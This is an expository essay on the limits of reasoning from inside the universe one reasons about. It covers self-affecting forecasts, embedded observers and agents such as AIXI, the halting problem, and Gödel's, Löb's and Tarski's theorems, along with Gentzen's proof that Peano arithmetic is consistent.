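# The limits of reasoning about the universe from inside it, and the analogy with Gödel's incompleteness theorems

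## What is special about reasoning from inside the world one reasons about?

An *embedded observer* is a person or device that is part of the system it describes or predicts. Every scientist is an embedded observer of the universe. An astronomer is made of matter that obeys the same laws as the stars, keeps records in ink or computer memory that take up physical space, and judges those records with a brain that the universe produced. Physicists, logicians and philosophers have tried to work out what being inside the universe prevents an observer from finding out. Many of them have compared these limits with the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which limit what a system of mathematical axioms can prove, including about itself.

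A forecast made from inside the world can change what it forecasts. Suppose a navigation service announces that a certain road will be quiet tomorrow morning, and drivers who read this switch to that road and fill it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry about such forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that altered the outcome, and that economic theory and statistics alone could therefore never forecast the economy. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, drew the contrast with astronomy. Halley's comet keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers publish, whereas a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent can ruin the bank. Merton thought this peculiar to human affairs, which seems too narrow. The same trouble can arise wherever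 a forecast can causally affect the thing forecast, as it would with a traffic light that adjusted itself to published forecasts.

A public forecast can still come true if people's response to it changes without jumps as the forecast changes. If ŷ is the announced share of drivers who will take the road, and R(ŷ) is the share who take it after reading the announcement, then the forecast is correct when ŷ = R(ŷ). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, pointed out that such a number must exist whenever R is continuous. On a square plot of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. If R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ, for instance, the service can announce 50 per cent and be right.

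Now suppose that 80 per cent of drivers take the road whenever the announced figure is below 50 per cent, and 20 per cent take it otherwise. Every figure the service could announce is then wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a similar problem even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets round the jump in drivers' response by randomising the forecast. The traffic service could announce a figure just under 50 per cent on half of the mornings and just over 50 per cent on the rest. The road would carry 80 per cent of drivers on some days and 20 per cent on others, which averages to the 50 per cent announced. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always efficiently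 find forecasts that match outcomes on average in this way. However, drivers in this example learn nothing from the announcement, and Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

### The view from outside and the view from inside

Merton's astronomer describes a comet from outside, in a notebook that is separate from the comet and has no effect on it. Physicists usually treat the whole world this way, as though they stood outside it.

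Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to illustrate the difference between reasoning from outside a world and from inside it. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it, and her decisions are also facts about it. The best-known formal model of an ideal learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, resembles Alexei. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the rule by which it acts. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, but no program can simulate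 AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses, and the usual guarantees about its learning no longer apply.

An observer inside even a simple physical world may be unable to learn everything about it. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, study a model of classical particles with deterministic laws, in which the observer is itself a group of particles and can learn about an object only by interacting with it. Seen from outside, the model contains no uncertainty. Yet an observer with only partial information about the starting state of its measuring apparatus can learn at most half of the object's variables, even if its record is its own complete physical state. This shows that determinism alone does not make everything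 knowable from inside, but the figure of one half may not hold in the actual universe, because the model allows only a restricted set of interactions.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Popular accounts tend to speak of "understanding the universe from within" as if this were one undertaking. It covers at least three.

*Predicting the whole* means working out what the universe will do, including what the predictor itself will do. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future from the present state of the universe. Wolpert (2007) argues in *Physical limits of inference* that Laplace was, in a limited sense, wrong even about a classical universe without chaos. He uses an abstract model called an *inference device*, which represents anything in the universe that observes, predicts or remembers.

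*Knowing one's own complete state* concerns only the present. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) concludes that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The conclusion covers both classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change.

One worry about trying to show that one's own reasoning is reliable is that any argument for this has to use that same reasoning. The problem does not concern the future or the positions of particles, and it also has formal versions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an obstacle, which they name after the logician Martin Löb, to consistently trusting reasoning systems more powerful than one's own.

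Succeeding at one of these would not mean succeeding at the others. A reasoner with a perfect list of every particle in its brain would still have to use that brain to judge whether it reasons well, and a proof that it reasons well would not enable it to predict tomorrow's weather. So an impossibility theorem about self-measurement is not by itself evidence that self-justification is impossible.

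### Limits of principle and limits of practice

A *practical limit* comes from finite memory, time, precision, computing power or reach. Weather forecasting is an example. Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, attributes its unreliability to limited data, which consist of a few ground-level measurements and satellite photographs. Better instruments and faster computers ease limits of this kind.

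A *principled limit* is one that would remain even if the reasoner had unlimited memory, time, precision and computing power. Suppose a forecaster has to announce whether a listener will raise a hand in the next minute, and the listener is determined to do the opposite of whatever the forecaster announces. No amount of computing power would let the forecaster announce the correct answer, because the listener will act to make any announcement false. The forecaster may still understand the listener perfectly, and could write the correct answer in a sealed note after making a false announcement.

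Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, treats the limits on inference devices as limits in principle. They would hold even in a finite universe with no chaotic processes, and even for agents that could compute more than any ordinary computer or send signals faster than light. Other limits have to be classified case by case. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, list many reasons why an observer may fail to know something. They class imprecise instruments and astronomically long calculations as obstacles that depend on technology, separate from logical paradoxes, bounds on how much information a region of space can hold, and the laws that govern how systems interact.

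### Proof and computation

We need some terms from logic to make this exact. A *formal system* is a precise language with axioms and rules, in which a computer can check whether something is a proof. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The main example will be *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern addition and multiplication and include induction, the principle that if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every natural number.

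A system is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction and *sound* if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, because the two halves of a contradiction cannot both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound, such as a toy system whose only axiom is "7 is an even number" and which cannot prove that 7 is not even.

A question with many instances, such as "is this number prime?", is *computable*, or *decidable*, if a single program gives the correct answer to every instance after finitely many steps. The definition doesn't limit how many steps or how much memory the program may use. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* quotes Alan Turing's measure of what such a procedure can do: "a man provided with paper, pencil and rubber, and subject to strict discipline". Gödel came to think that Turing's work had finally made the idea of a formal system precise, as a mechanical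 procedure for producing formulas, and in this sense proof and computation are nearly the same subject.

### The diagonal argument and the halting problem

A *diagonal argument* is a proof that constructs an item that differs from every item on a list, or from every answer a device can give. Programs are finite texts, so one can put them in a numbered list. The table below shows a small, invented part of that list. Each entry shows whether a program eventually halts or runs forever when given a particular number as input.

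| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **halts** | runs forever | halts | halts |
| Program 2 | halts | **halts** | runs forever | halts |
| Program 3 | runs forever | runs forever | **runs forever** | halts |
| Program 4 | halts | runs forever | halts | **runs forever** |
| Flipped diagonal | runs forever | runs forever | halts | halts |

The last row reverses each entry on the bold diagonal. It differs from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and from program *n* on input *n* for every *n*, so no program in the list behaves like it.

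That is not a paradox, because some patterns of behaviour do not belong to any program. A contradiction arises only if someone claims to have a program that can fill in the table. The *halting problem* is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. The proof that no program solves it is as follows.

1. Suppose that a program D does solve it. Given the numbers *p* and *m*, D always finishes, and outputs "yes" if program *p* halts on input *m* and "no" if it does not.
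2. Write a new program Q that contains D as a part. Given a number *n*, Q runs D to find out whether program *n* halts on input *n*. If D outputs "yes", Q enters an endless loop. If D outputs "no", Q halts at once.
3. Q is a program, so it has a place in the list. Call its number *k*.
4. Start Q on the input *k*. If D outputs "yes", meaning that program *k* halts on input *k*, then Q loops forever, and Q is program *k*, so D was wrong. If D outputs "no", Q halts, and D was wrong again.
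5. D therefore gives a wrong output in at least one case, which contradicts the supposition in step 1. No such program exists.

Q is like the listener who does the opposite of the announcement, except that it follows a few lines of code instead of relying on human resolve. Some other program, one that Q does not run, may give the right answer about Q, just as a sealed note may correctly predict what the listener does. But anyone can then write a new Q that runs that program and does the opposite of what it predicts. So the theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, without identifying a particular program whose behaviour can never be known.

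Such a method would have settled Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can search for a counterexample and halt when it finds one, so it halts exactly if the conjecture is false. If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it long enough. Anyone can also recognise the simpler kind of endless run, in which the machine returns to an earlier state and repeats. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) explain in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the difficulty lies with programs that run forever without repeating.

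More computing power does not remove the limit. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the result holds for essentially any notion of computability, including machines with an *oracle*, a hypothetical component that supplies answers no ordinary program could compute. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem could decide whether any ordinary program halts, but the same proof shows that it could not decide this for all machines with the same oracle. If a machine has a fixed amount of memory, it has only finitely many states, so a big enough outside computer can determine whether it halts by tracking it until it stops or repeats a state. Svozil (2018), in *Undecidability everywhere?*, notes that it then matters whether the prediction would arrive in time to be useful, and what happens when a finite predictor tries to predict itself.

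The theorem also implies that no program can decide, for every statement, whether PA proves it. If a program halts, PA can prove that it halts, because the finite record of the run can be written into the proof line by line. If the program does not halt, PA has no proof that it does, because PA is sound. A program that could decide which statements PA proves would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

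Hamkins and Nenu found no halting problem in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit the halting theorem to it. Turing's machines are meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He used a diagonal argument, flipping the *n*th digit of the *n*th machine's output, to show that no program can tell which machines go on printing digits forever. From this he derived that no program can tell whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, which is nearly the same as the halting problem. The familiar proof by self-reference appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

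### Why people have thought of Gödel

Gödel's proof represents statements *about* arithmetic by statements *of* arithmetic, so a formal system can in effect describe itself. Hawking saw the same arrangement in physics, remarking in his 2002 lecture that "we are not angels, who view the universe from the outside". Physicists and their models are part of the universe that the models describe, so a physical theory refers to itself, and one might expect it to be either inconsistent or incomplete.

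Svozil argues from computers instead. Engineers can build a universal computer, one able to run any program, out of physical parts, at least if its memory can grow without bound. Whether it will ever halt on a given task is then a question about a physical object's future, and no program can answer every such question. Wolpert likens the impossibility results for inference devices to this halting theorem, but stresses that the devices need no capacity for self-reference. Svozil traces attempts to apply incompleteness to physics back to two papers that the philosopher Karl Popper published in 1950. According to Svozil, Gödel did not believe the incompleteness theorems were relevant to physics, and the physicist John Wheeler suspected that Einstein's low opinion of quantum theory was part of the reason.

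## What did Gödel prove about systems that describe themselves?

A system is *complete* if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The halting theorem already implies that PA is not complete. If it were, a program could determine whether PA proves any given statement by generating every possible proof in turn until it reached one that ended in the statement or its negation, but no program can determine this for every statement.

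Gödel's own proof came five years before Turing's paper and shows more. It constructs a specific statement that PA can neither prove nor disprove, and the same method works for every similar system. It also leads to a second theorem, about whether a system can prove its own consistency.

### Turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) has symbols for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication, equality and the basic logical words, but none for "formula" or "proof". To get around this, Gödel gave every symbol a number and then combined the numbers of the symbols in a formula into a single code number.

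One way to turn formulas into numbers uses primes. Suppose the symbols 0, = and S (which means "the next number after") have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The formula 0 = 0 then has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. The false formula S0 = 0, which means that 1 equals 0, has the code 2³ × 3¹ × 5² × 7¹ = 4,200. Each number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can work back from the code to the formula.

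Facts about formulas now become facts about numbers. For instance, a formula begins with S exactly when its code is divisible by 8 but not by 16. A list of formulas can also have a code, with the codes of its lines as exponents. "This list is a proof" then becomes a long but purely arithmetical condition on a number. The choice of coding hardly matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there only needs to be a mechanical procedure for getting from each expression to its code and back.

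Let Proof(x, y) be the formula of arithmetic which expresses that x is the code of a proof in PA of the statement with code y. Checking a proof is routine, and PA can reproduce any such check, so for any two particular numbers x and y, PA proves Proof(x, y) if it is true and proves its negation if it is false. The *provability predicate* is the formula "there is an x such that Proof(x, y)". We write □P for this formula with the code of P in place of y, so □P expresses that PA proves P.

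If PA proves P, then some number is the code of the proof. PA can verify that number, so PA also proves □P. The case where PA does not prove P is harder, because the claim that no number is the code of a proof of P covers infinitely many numbers, and checking them one at a time never finishes.

### How a sentence can refer to itself

A sentence can contain a description of its own code, but not the code itself, because under a coding like the one above, a formula's code is larger than any number written out in it. In *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, McCullough (1995) shows in a few lines how to construct such a sentence.

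Let sub(i, j) be the code of the formula that results from taking formula number i and replacing its variable with the number j. This is a mechanical operation on codes, so arithmetic can express it. Now consider this formula, which has one variable:

> The formula with code sub(x, x) has no proof in PA.

It has a code of its own. Real codes of this kind are astronomically large, but let us pretend that it is 5,000. Replace x with 5,000 and call the resulting sentence G:

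> The formula with code sub(5,000, 5,000) has no proof in PA.

Replacing the variable in formula 5,000 with 5,000 gives G, so sub(5,000, 5,000) is by definition the code of G. Therefore, G is true if and only if PA does not prove G.

Feeding formula number n the number n is the same move as going down the diagonal in the table of programs. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, and it proves

> G ↔ ¬□G

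where ↔ means "if and only if" and ¬ means "not". The construction works for any property that arithmetic can express. According to the *diagonal lemma*, for every formula A(x) with one variable there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ A(code of D).

People often paraphrase G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against reading this too literally, since the lemma guarantees only that G and the statement that G is not provable have the same truth value, not the same meaning. G itself is a claim about whole numbers, and the proofs below use only the equivalence.

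### The first incompleteness theorem

The theorem applies to any formal system F that contains a small amount of arithmetic. *Robinson arithmetic*, which consists of seven basic axioms about the next number, addition and multiplication and has no principle of induction, is enough. F need not even be about numbers, as long as one can translate Robinson arithmetic into it, as one can with the usual axioms of set theory. If G is the Gödel sentence built for F, then:

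- if F is consistent, F does not prove G;
- if F is *1-consistent*, F does not prove ¬G.

A system is 1-consistent if it never proves that some number has a mechanically checkable property while also proving that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. Every sound system is 1-consistent, and every 1-consistent system is consistent.

The proof goes as follows, with □ now standing for provability in F.

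1. Suppose that F proves G. Some number is then the code of this proof, so F also proves □G.
2. F proves G ↔ ¬□G, so from G it also proves ¬□G. This contradicts □G, so F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G.
3. Suppose instead that F is 1-consistent and proves ¬G. By the equivalence, F proves □G, which states that some number is the code of a proof of G.
4. F is consistent, so it has no proof of ¬G's opposite, G. For each particular number, F therefore proves that this number is not the code of a proof of G. Together with step 3, this means that F is not 1-consistent after all. So a 1-consistent F does not prove ¬G.

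If F is consistent, G is also true, because G is equivalent to the claim that no number is the code of a proof of G in F, and by step 2 there is no such proof.

The theorem is only about proof in a given system, so it does not show that some truths have no proof of any kind. If G is added to F as a new axiom, the enlarged system proves G in one line. But the enlarged system also meets the conditions of the theorem, so it has a Gödel sentence of its own. Adding more axioms will never make the system complete, as long as it stays consistent and a program can tell which statements are axioms.

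In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough for both halves of the theorem if one uses a different sentence. Let a proof of P "count" if no proof of ¬P has a smaller code, and let R be a sentence equivalent to "no proof of R counts". Suppose that a consistent F has a proof of R with code n. For each number below n, F can prove that it is not the code of a proof of ¬R. So F proves that its proof of R counts, and hence proves ¬R. Suppose instead that F has a proof of ¬R with code n. F can then prove that no number up to n is the code of a proof of R. F can therefore prove that any proof of R would have a larger code than the proof of ¬R and so would not count, which is equivalent to R. Either way F would be inconsistent, so a consistent F proves neither R nor ¬R.

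Sentences like G and R look contrived, but PA also fails to settle some questions a mathematician would naturally ask. For example, take a whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written this way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, then replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it gives 4, 26, 41, 60, then keeps climbing for an enormous number of steps. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this.

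### Löb's theorem

For the second theorem, PA has to be able to prove some general facts about its own provability predicate. Logicians call these the *derivability conditions*. For all statements P and Q, where → means "if … then":

- D1: if PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- D2: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3: PA proves □P → □□P.

We have already seen why D1 holds. D2 holds because joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P and adding Q as the last line gives a proof of Q, and PA can prove that this always works. D3 is the argument for D1 carried out inside PA. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts the full proof of D3 at about a dozen tedious pages. *A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi, 2019) credits the first two conditions to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and the third to Martin Löb. Hilbert and Bernays published the first detailed proof of the second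 incompleteness theorem in 1939.

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own *provability*, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. He wanted to know whether PA proves H itself, and neither answer leads to an immediate contradiction. Löb showed in 1955 that PA does prove H. This follows from the more general *Löb's theorem*, which states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

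Löb's proof resembles a puzzle called Curry's paradox. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then pigs can fly". Suppose C is true. Then what it claims is correct, and since its "if" part is satisfied, pigs can fly. We have shown that if C is true, pigs can fly. But that is what C claims, so C is true, and pigs can fly. Löb's proof has the same structure, with "provable" in place of "true".

Assume that PA proves □P → P.

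1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → P).
2. PA therefore proves ψ → (□ψ → P), and by D1 it proves □(ψ → (□ψ → P)).
3. Using D2 twice to distribute the box, PA proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □P).
4. By D3, PA proves □ψ → □□ψ.
5. From steps 3 and 4, PA proves □ψ → □P.
6. By the assumption, PA proves □P → P, so it proves □ψ → P.
7. The right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1 is □ψ → P, so PA proves ψ.
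8. By D1, PA proves □ψ.
9. From steps 6 and 8, PA proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. Because PA is sound, this statement is true for every P, but PA can prove it only when PA also proves P. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if it can prove Goldbach's conjecture itself.

### The second incompleteness theorem

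Now let P be the false statement 0 = 1. The conditional □P → P becomes "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Because PA proves 0 ≠ 1, this conditional is equivalent in PA to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that PA does not prove 0 = 1. This is the usual way to express PA's consistency in arithmetic, and it is called Con(PA). By Löb's theorem, if PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). The same is true of every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to satisfy the three conditions.

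Gödel took a different route in 1931, when he only sketched the proof. The first half of the first theorem shows that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G. That argument is elementary enough to carry out in PA, so PA proves Con(PA) → G. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. PA also proves that G and Con(PA) are equivalent, which makes G look less contrived. John von Neumann, who had heard Gödel announce the first theorem at a conference in September 1930, worked out the second independently and wrote to him about it in November, but Gödel had already submitted a paper that included it.

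PA comes close to proving its own consistency. Grobner (2026) explains in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that if PA is consistent, then for each particular number n, PA proves that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. But PA cannot prove the single statement that this is so for *all* n.

One can add the false axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA without causing a contradiction, because otherwise PA would prove Con(PA), which it cannot. The enlarged system proves that some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves, for each particular number, that it is not such a code. So the system is consistent but not 1-consistent, and it disproves its own Gödel sentence. This is why the second half of the first theorem needs a condition stronger than consistency when it is stated for Gödel's sentence.

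A system like this is possible because structures other than the natural numbers also satisfy the axioms of PA. These structures contain extra "infinite" elements that come after all the natural numbers, and in some of them an extra element meets the formal definition of a proof of 0 = 1. Dawson (2006), in *Gödel and the limits of logic*, mentions Thoralf Skolem's result that structures with extra elements remain even if one takes every true statement about the natural numbers as an axiom.

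The second theorem also limits what PA can prove about individual statements. Whenever PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable in PA. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that even one statement is unprovable in PA. Everything follows from a contradiction, so PA proves □(0 = 1) → □P for every statement P. If PA could prove ¬□P for some P, it could therefore prove ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(PA).

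All of this depends on how one expresses "provable". Under Rosser's definition, a proof of 0 = 1 counts only if no proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller code. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code m. PA also proves that no number up to m codes a proof of 0 = 1, and any proof with a larger code would not count. So PA proves that it has no proof of 0 = 1 that counts. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that some Rosser predicates satisfy D2 and some satisfy D3. No Rosser predicate can satisfy both, because the second theorem would then apply to it.

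This trick probably achieves nothing. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, discusses systems with consistency "built in", where a proof is valid only if no proof of the opposite is as short or shorter. Such a system can prove its own consistency, but Whittle objects that this trivialises the question. The same treatment would make even Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of arithmetic consistent, which Bertrand Russell had found to be inconsistent, and we would learn nothing about whether Frege's axioms were any good.

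Even for more ordinary predicates, the wording of the consistency statement can matter. One can state consistency as "PA never proves both a statement and its negation", as "PA does not prove 0 ≠ 0", or as "there is something that PA does not prove". These are equivalent for the standard provability predicate. But Kurahashi shows that for some unusual predicates that satisfy D1, D2 and D3, PA proves the third statement, which is the one closest to Gödel's original.

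### Arithmetic cannot define its own truth

PA can express that a given statement is provable in PA, but not that a given statement is true. Alfred Tarski proved that there is no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic for which True(code of A) ↔ A holds for every arithmetical sentence A. This result is known as *Tarski's theorem*.

If such a formula existed, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(code of L). But L would also be equivalent to True(code of L), so True(code of L) would hold exactly if it did not. This is the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", except that here the contradiction shows only that the formula does not exist.

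Tarski's theorem gives another way to see that PA is incomplete. Arithmetic can define the set of sentences PA proves but not the set of true sentences, so the two sets must differ. Since PA proves only true sentences, there must be true sentences it does not prove. Gödel first found incompleteness this way in 1930, though Tarski usually gets the credit for the theorem about truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the philosophers around Gödel in Vienna were suspicious of the notion of truth. He therefore worked hard to remove it from his proof, which is where technical conditions such as 1-consistency come from.

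The theorem also explains why PA's soundness cannot be stated in a single sentence of PA: "Everything that PA proves is true" needs a word for truth. The closest substitute in PA is the *reflection principle*, stated separately for each sentence, as □P → P, □Q → Q, and so on. Löb's theorem determines which of these PA can prove. A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define arithmetical truth, but not truth for its own sentences.

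### Theories that escape

Gödel's theorems do not apply to every theory about numbers. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication is complete, and that a program can decide whether any statement in it is true. Thoralf Skolem obtained a similar result for multiplication without addition in 1930. Neither theory can express enough about numbers to describe formulas and proofs by their codes.

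More surprisingly, the elementary theory of the real numbers is also complete and decidable, as Tarski showed, even though it has both addition and multiplication. ("Elementary" means that its statements are about individual numbers, not arbitrary sets of them.) The same is true of elementary Euclidean geometry. The theory of the real numbers can be easier than that of the whole numbers, even though the reals include them, because its language has no way to single out the whole numbers, and codes are whole numbers.

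The difference shows up in equations such as x² + y² = 3, which has infinitely many real solutions but no integer solutions. Tarski's method can decide whether any polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a real solution, however many variables it has. No general method can do the same for integer solutions, as Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich showed in work completed in 1970. It follows that for every 1-consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is an equation that has no integer solution, but the system cannot prove that it has none.

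Another exception is the set of *all* true sentences of arithmetic. It is sound, and it is complete because for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. But it isn't a formal system, because no program can list its members. If a program could, we could determine whether any given computation halts by waiting for the arithmetic sentence coding either "it halts" or "it never halts" to appear on the list.

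McCullough argues that incompleteness also limits reasoners with greater powers than computers, and that even experts commonly misunderstand this. On his account, any theory that can express facts about its own formulas and define which sentences are its own theorems is either unsound or incomplete, whether or not a program can list those theorems. The set of arithmetical truths is an exception only because, by Tarski's theorem, arithmetic cannot define it. Suppose we add every truth of arithmetic to the standard axioms of set theory. No computer could list the resulting axioms, but the language of set theory can define them, so Gödel's argument still applies. Even a reasoner who somehow knew every truth of arithmetic would therefore face incompleteness when reasoning in a language rich enough to describe that knowledge.

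### What a proof of one's own consistency would be worth

PA cannot prove its own consistency, but such a proof would not by itself have shown that PA is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. If it proves both P and ¬P, then for any statement Q, it can derive "P or Q" from P, and then derive Q from "P or Q" and ¬P.

A proof inside PA that PA is consistent should not reassure someone who suspects that PA contains a hidden contradiction, because PA would also have such a proof if the suspicion were correct. Given the second theorem, the proof should alarm them, since PA can prove Con(PA) *only* if it is inconsistent. In this respect, the theorem rules out a proof that would have had little value anyway. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* likewise holds that a theory's proof of its own consistency would give no reason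 to believe that the theory is consistent.

Someone who doubts PA may still trust a small part of it, so a proof of Con(PA) that used only that part would be real evidence. The second theorem also rules out such a proof, because PA proves everything that any part of it proves. The theorem is an obstacle, too, to Hilbert's hope of securing all of mathematics by elementary reasoning about symbols.

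However, the theorem is not a reason to doubt PA, because if PA is consistent, we should expect it not to prove Con(PA). Even a system that proves its own *inconsistency* can be consistent. PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA) is an example, provided PA itself is consistent. Most people who are confident that PA is consistent are confident because its axioms seem plainly true of counting, adding and multiplying, and Gödel's theorem makes that reason neither stronger nor weaker.

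In a 1951 lecture, Gödel pointed out that no one can consistently claim to see with certainty that all the axioms on a definite list are correct and also believe that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, but their consistency does not follow from the axioms. It can be added as a new axiom, and the new system is sound if the old one was, but the new system cannot prove its own consistency either.

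## Can a formal system establish its own consistency some other way?

In the 1920s David Hilbert set out to protect mathematics from contradiction. Russell's paradox had shown that plausible axioms about sets can be inconsistent, and some mathematicians wanted to give up reasoning about infinite collections as completed wholes. Hilbert planned to write mathematics as a formal system and study its proofs as finite rows of symbols. He thought reasoning about such rows needed only *finitary* methods, meaning concrete calculations that never treat an infinite collection as a completed whole. If he could use these methods to show that no row of symbols is a proof of 0 = 1, mathematicians could keep using infinite sets without fear of contradiction.

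Most logicians think that PA can formalise every finitary argument. If so, the second incompleteness theorem rules out a finitary proof that PA is consistent. But Sergei Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, quotes Hilbert's 1934 view that Gödel's results only called for a sharper use of the finitary standpoint.

### Proofs that assume more than PA

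The easiest proof that PA is consistent is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so it cannot prove 0 = 1, which is false. By Tarski's theorem, PA cannot define the notion of truth that this argument uses. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF, can define it, so ZF proves Con(PA). But someone who doubts PA is unlikely to trust ZF more, since ZF makes much stronger claims about infinity.

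In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen found a proof that assumes much less. It uses *ordinals*, which extend the natural numbers. The first ordinal after all the natural numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω², ω^ω and taller towers of powers. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε₀. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite expression of this kind, so a computer can compare any two of them.

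A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. The first step down from ω, for example, leads to an ordinary number, perhaps a billion, and leaves at most a billion more steps. Goodstein's theorem rests on this fact. The sequence that begins 4, 26, 41 can be written as 2², then 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, then 2·4² + 2·4 + 1. Replacing the base with ω each time gives ω^ω, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. The ordinals fall at every step even while the numbers rise, so the sequence must stop.

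Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA. He then described a mechanical way to turn any proof of 0 = 1 into another proof of 0 = 1 with a smaller ordinal. If PA proved 0 = 1, repeating this would give an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals. There is no such sequence, so PA does not prove 0 = 1.

Apart from the claim that these sequences end, the argument needs only arithmetic far weaker than PA. PA can prove part of that claim. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) cites Gentzen's result that PA proves induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀. But PA cannot prove induction up to ε₀ itself, because it would then prove Con(PA).

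So Gentzen's proof can reassure someone who doubts PA's induction axioms for complicated statements but finds it clear that ordinals below ε₀ cannot decrease forever. It provides little reassurance to someone who distrusts induction more thoroughly, as the mathematician Edward Nelson did. In 2011 Nelson announced that he had proved PA *inconsistent*. He withdrew the proof after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, but he still called the consistency of PA an open problem.

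### Adding consistency statements again and again

Adding Con(PA) to PA gives a system, PA₁, that still cannot prove its own consistency, so one can add Con(PA₁) next, and so on. The system PA_ω combines the axioms of all these finite stages, and PA_ω+1 adds the statement that PA_ω is consistent. Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939. The process never ends, and each step adds another statement that we have to trust.

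Turing found that a progression of this kind can prove, as early as stage ω + 1, any true statement of the form "every number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. The result depends on a trick in how one describes the axioms of stage ω, so it isn't an escape from incompleteness.

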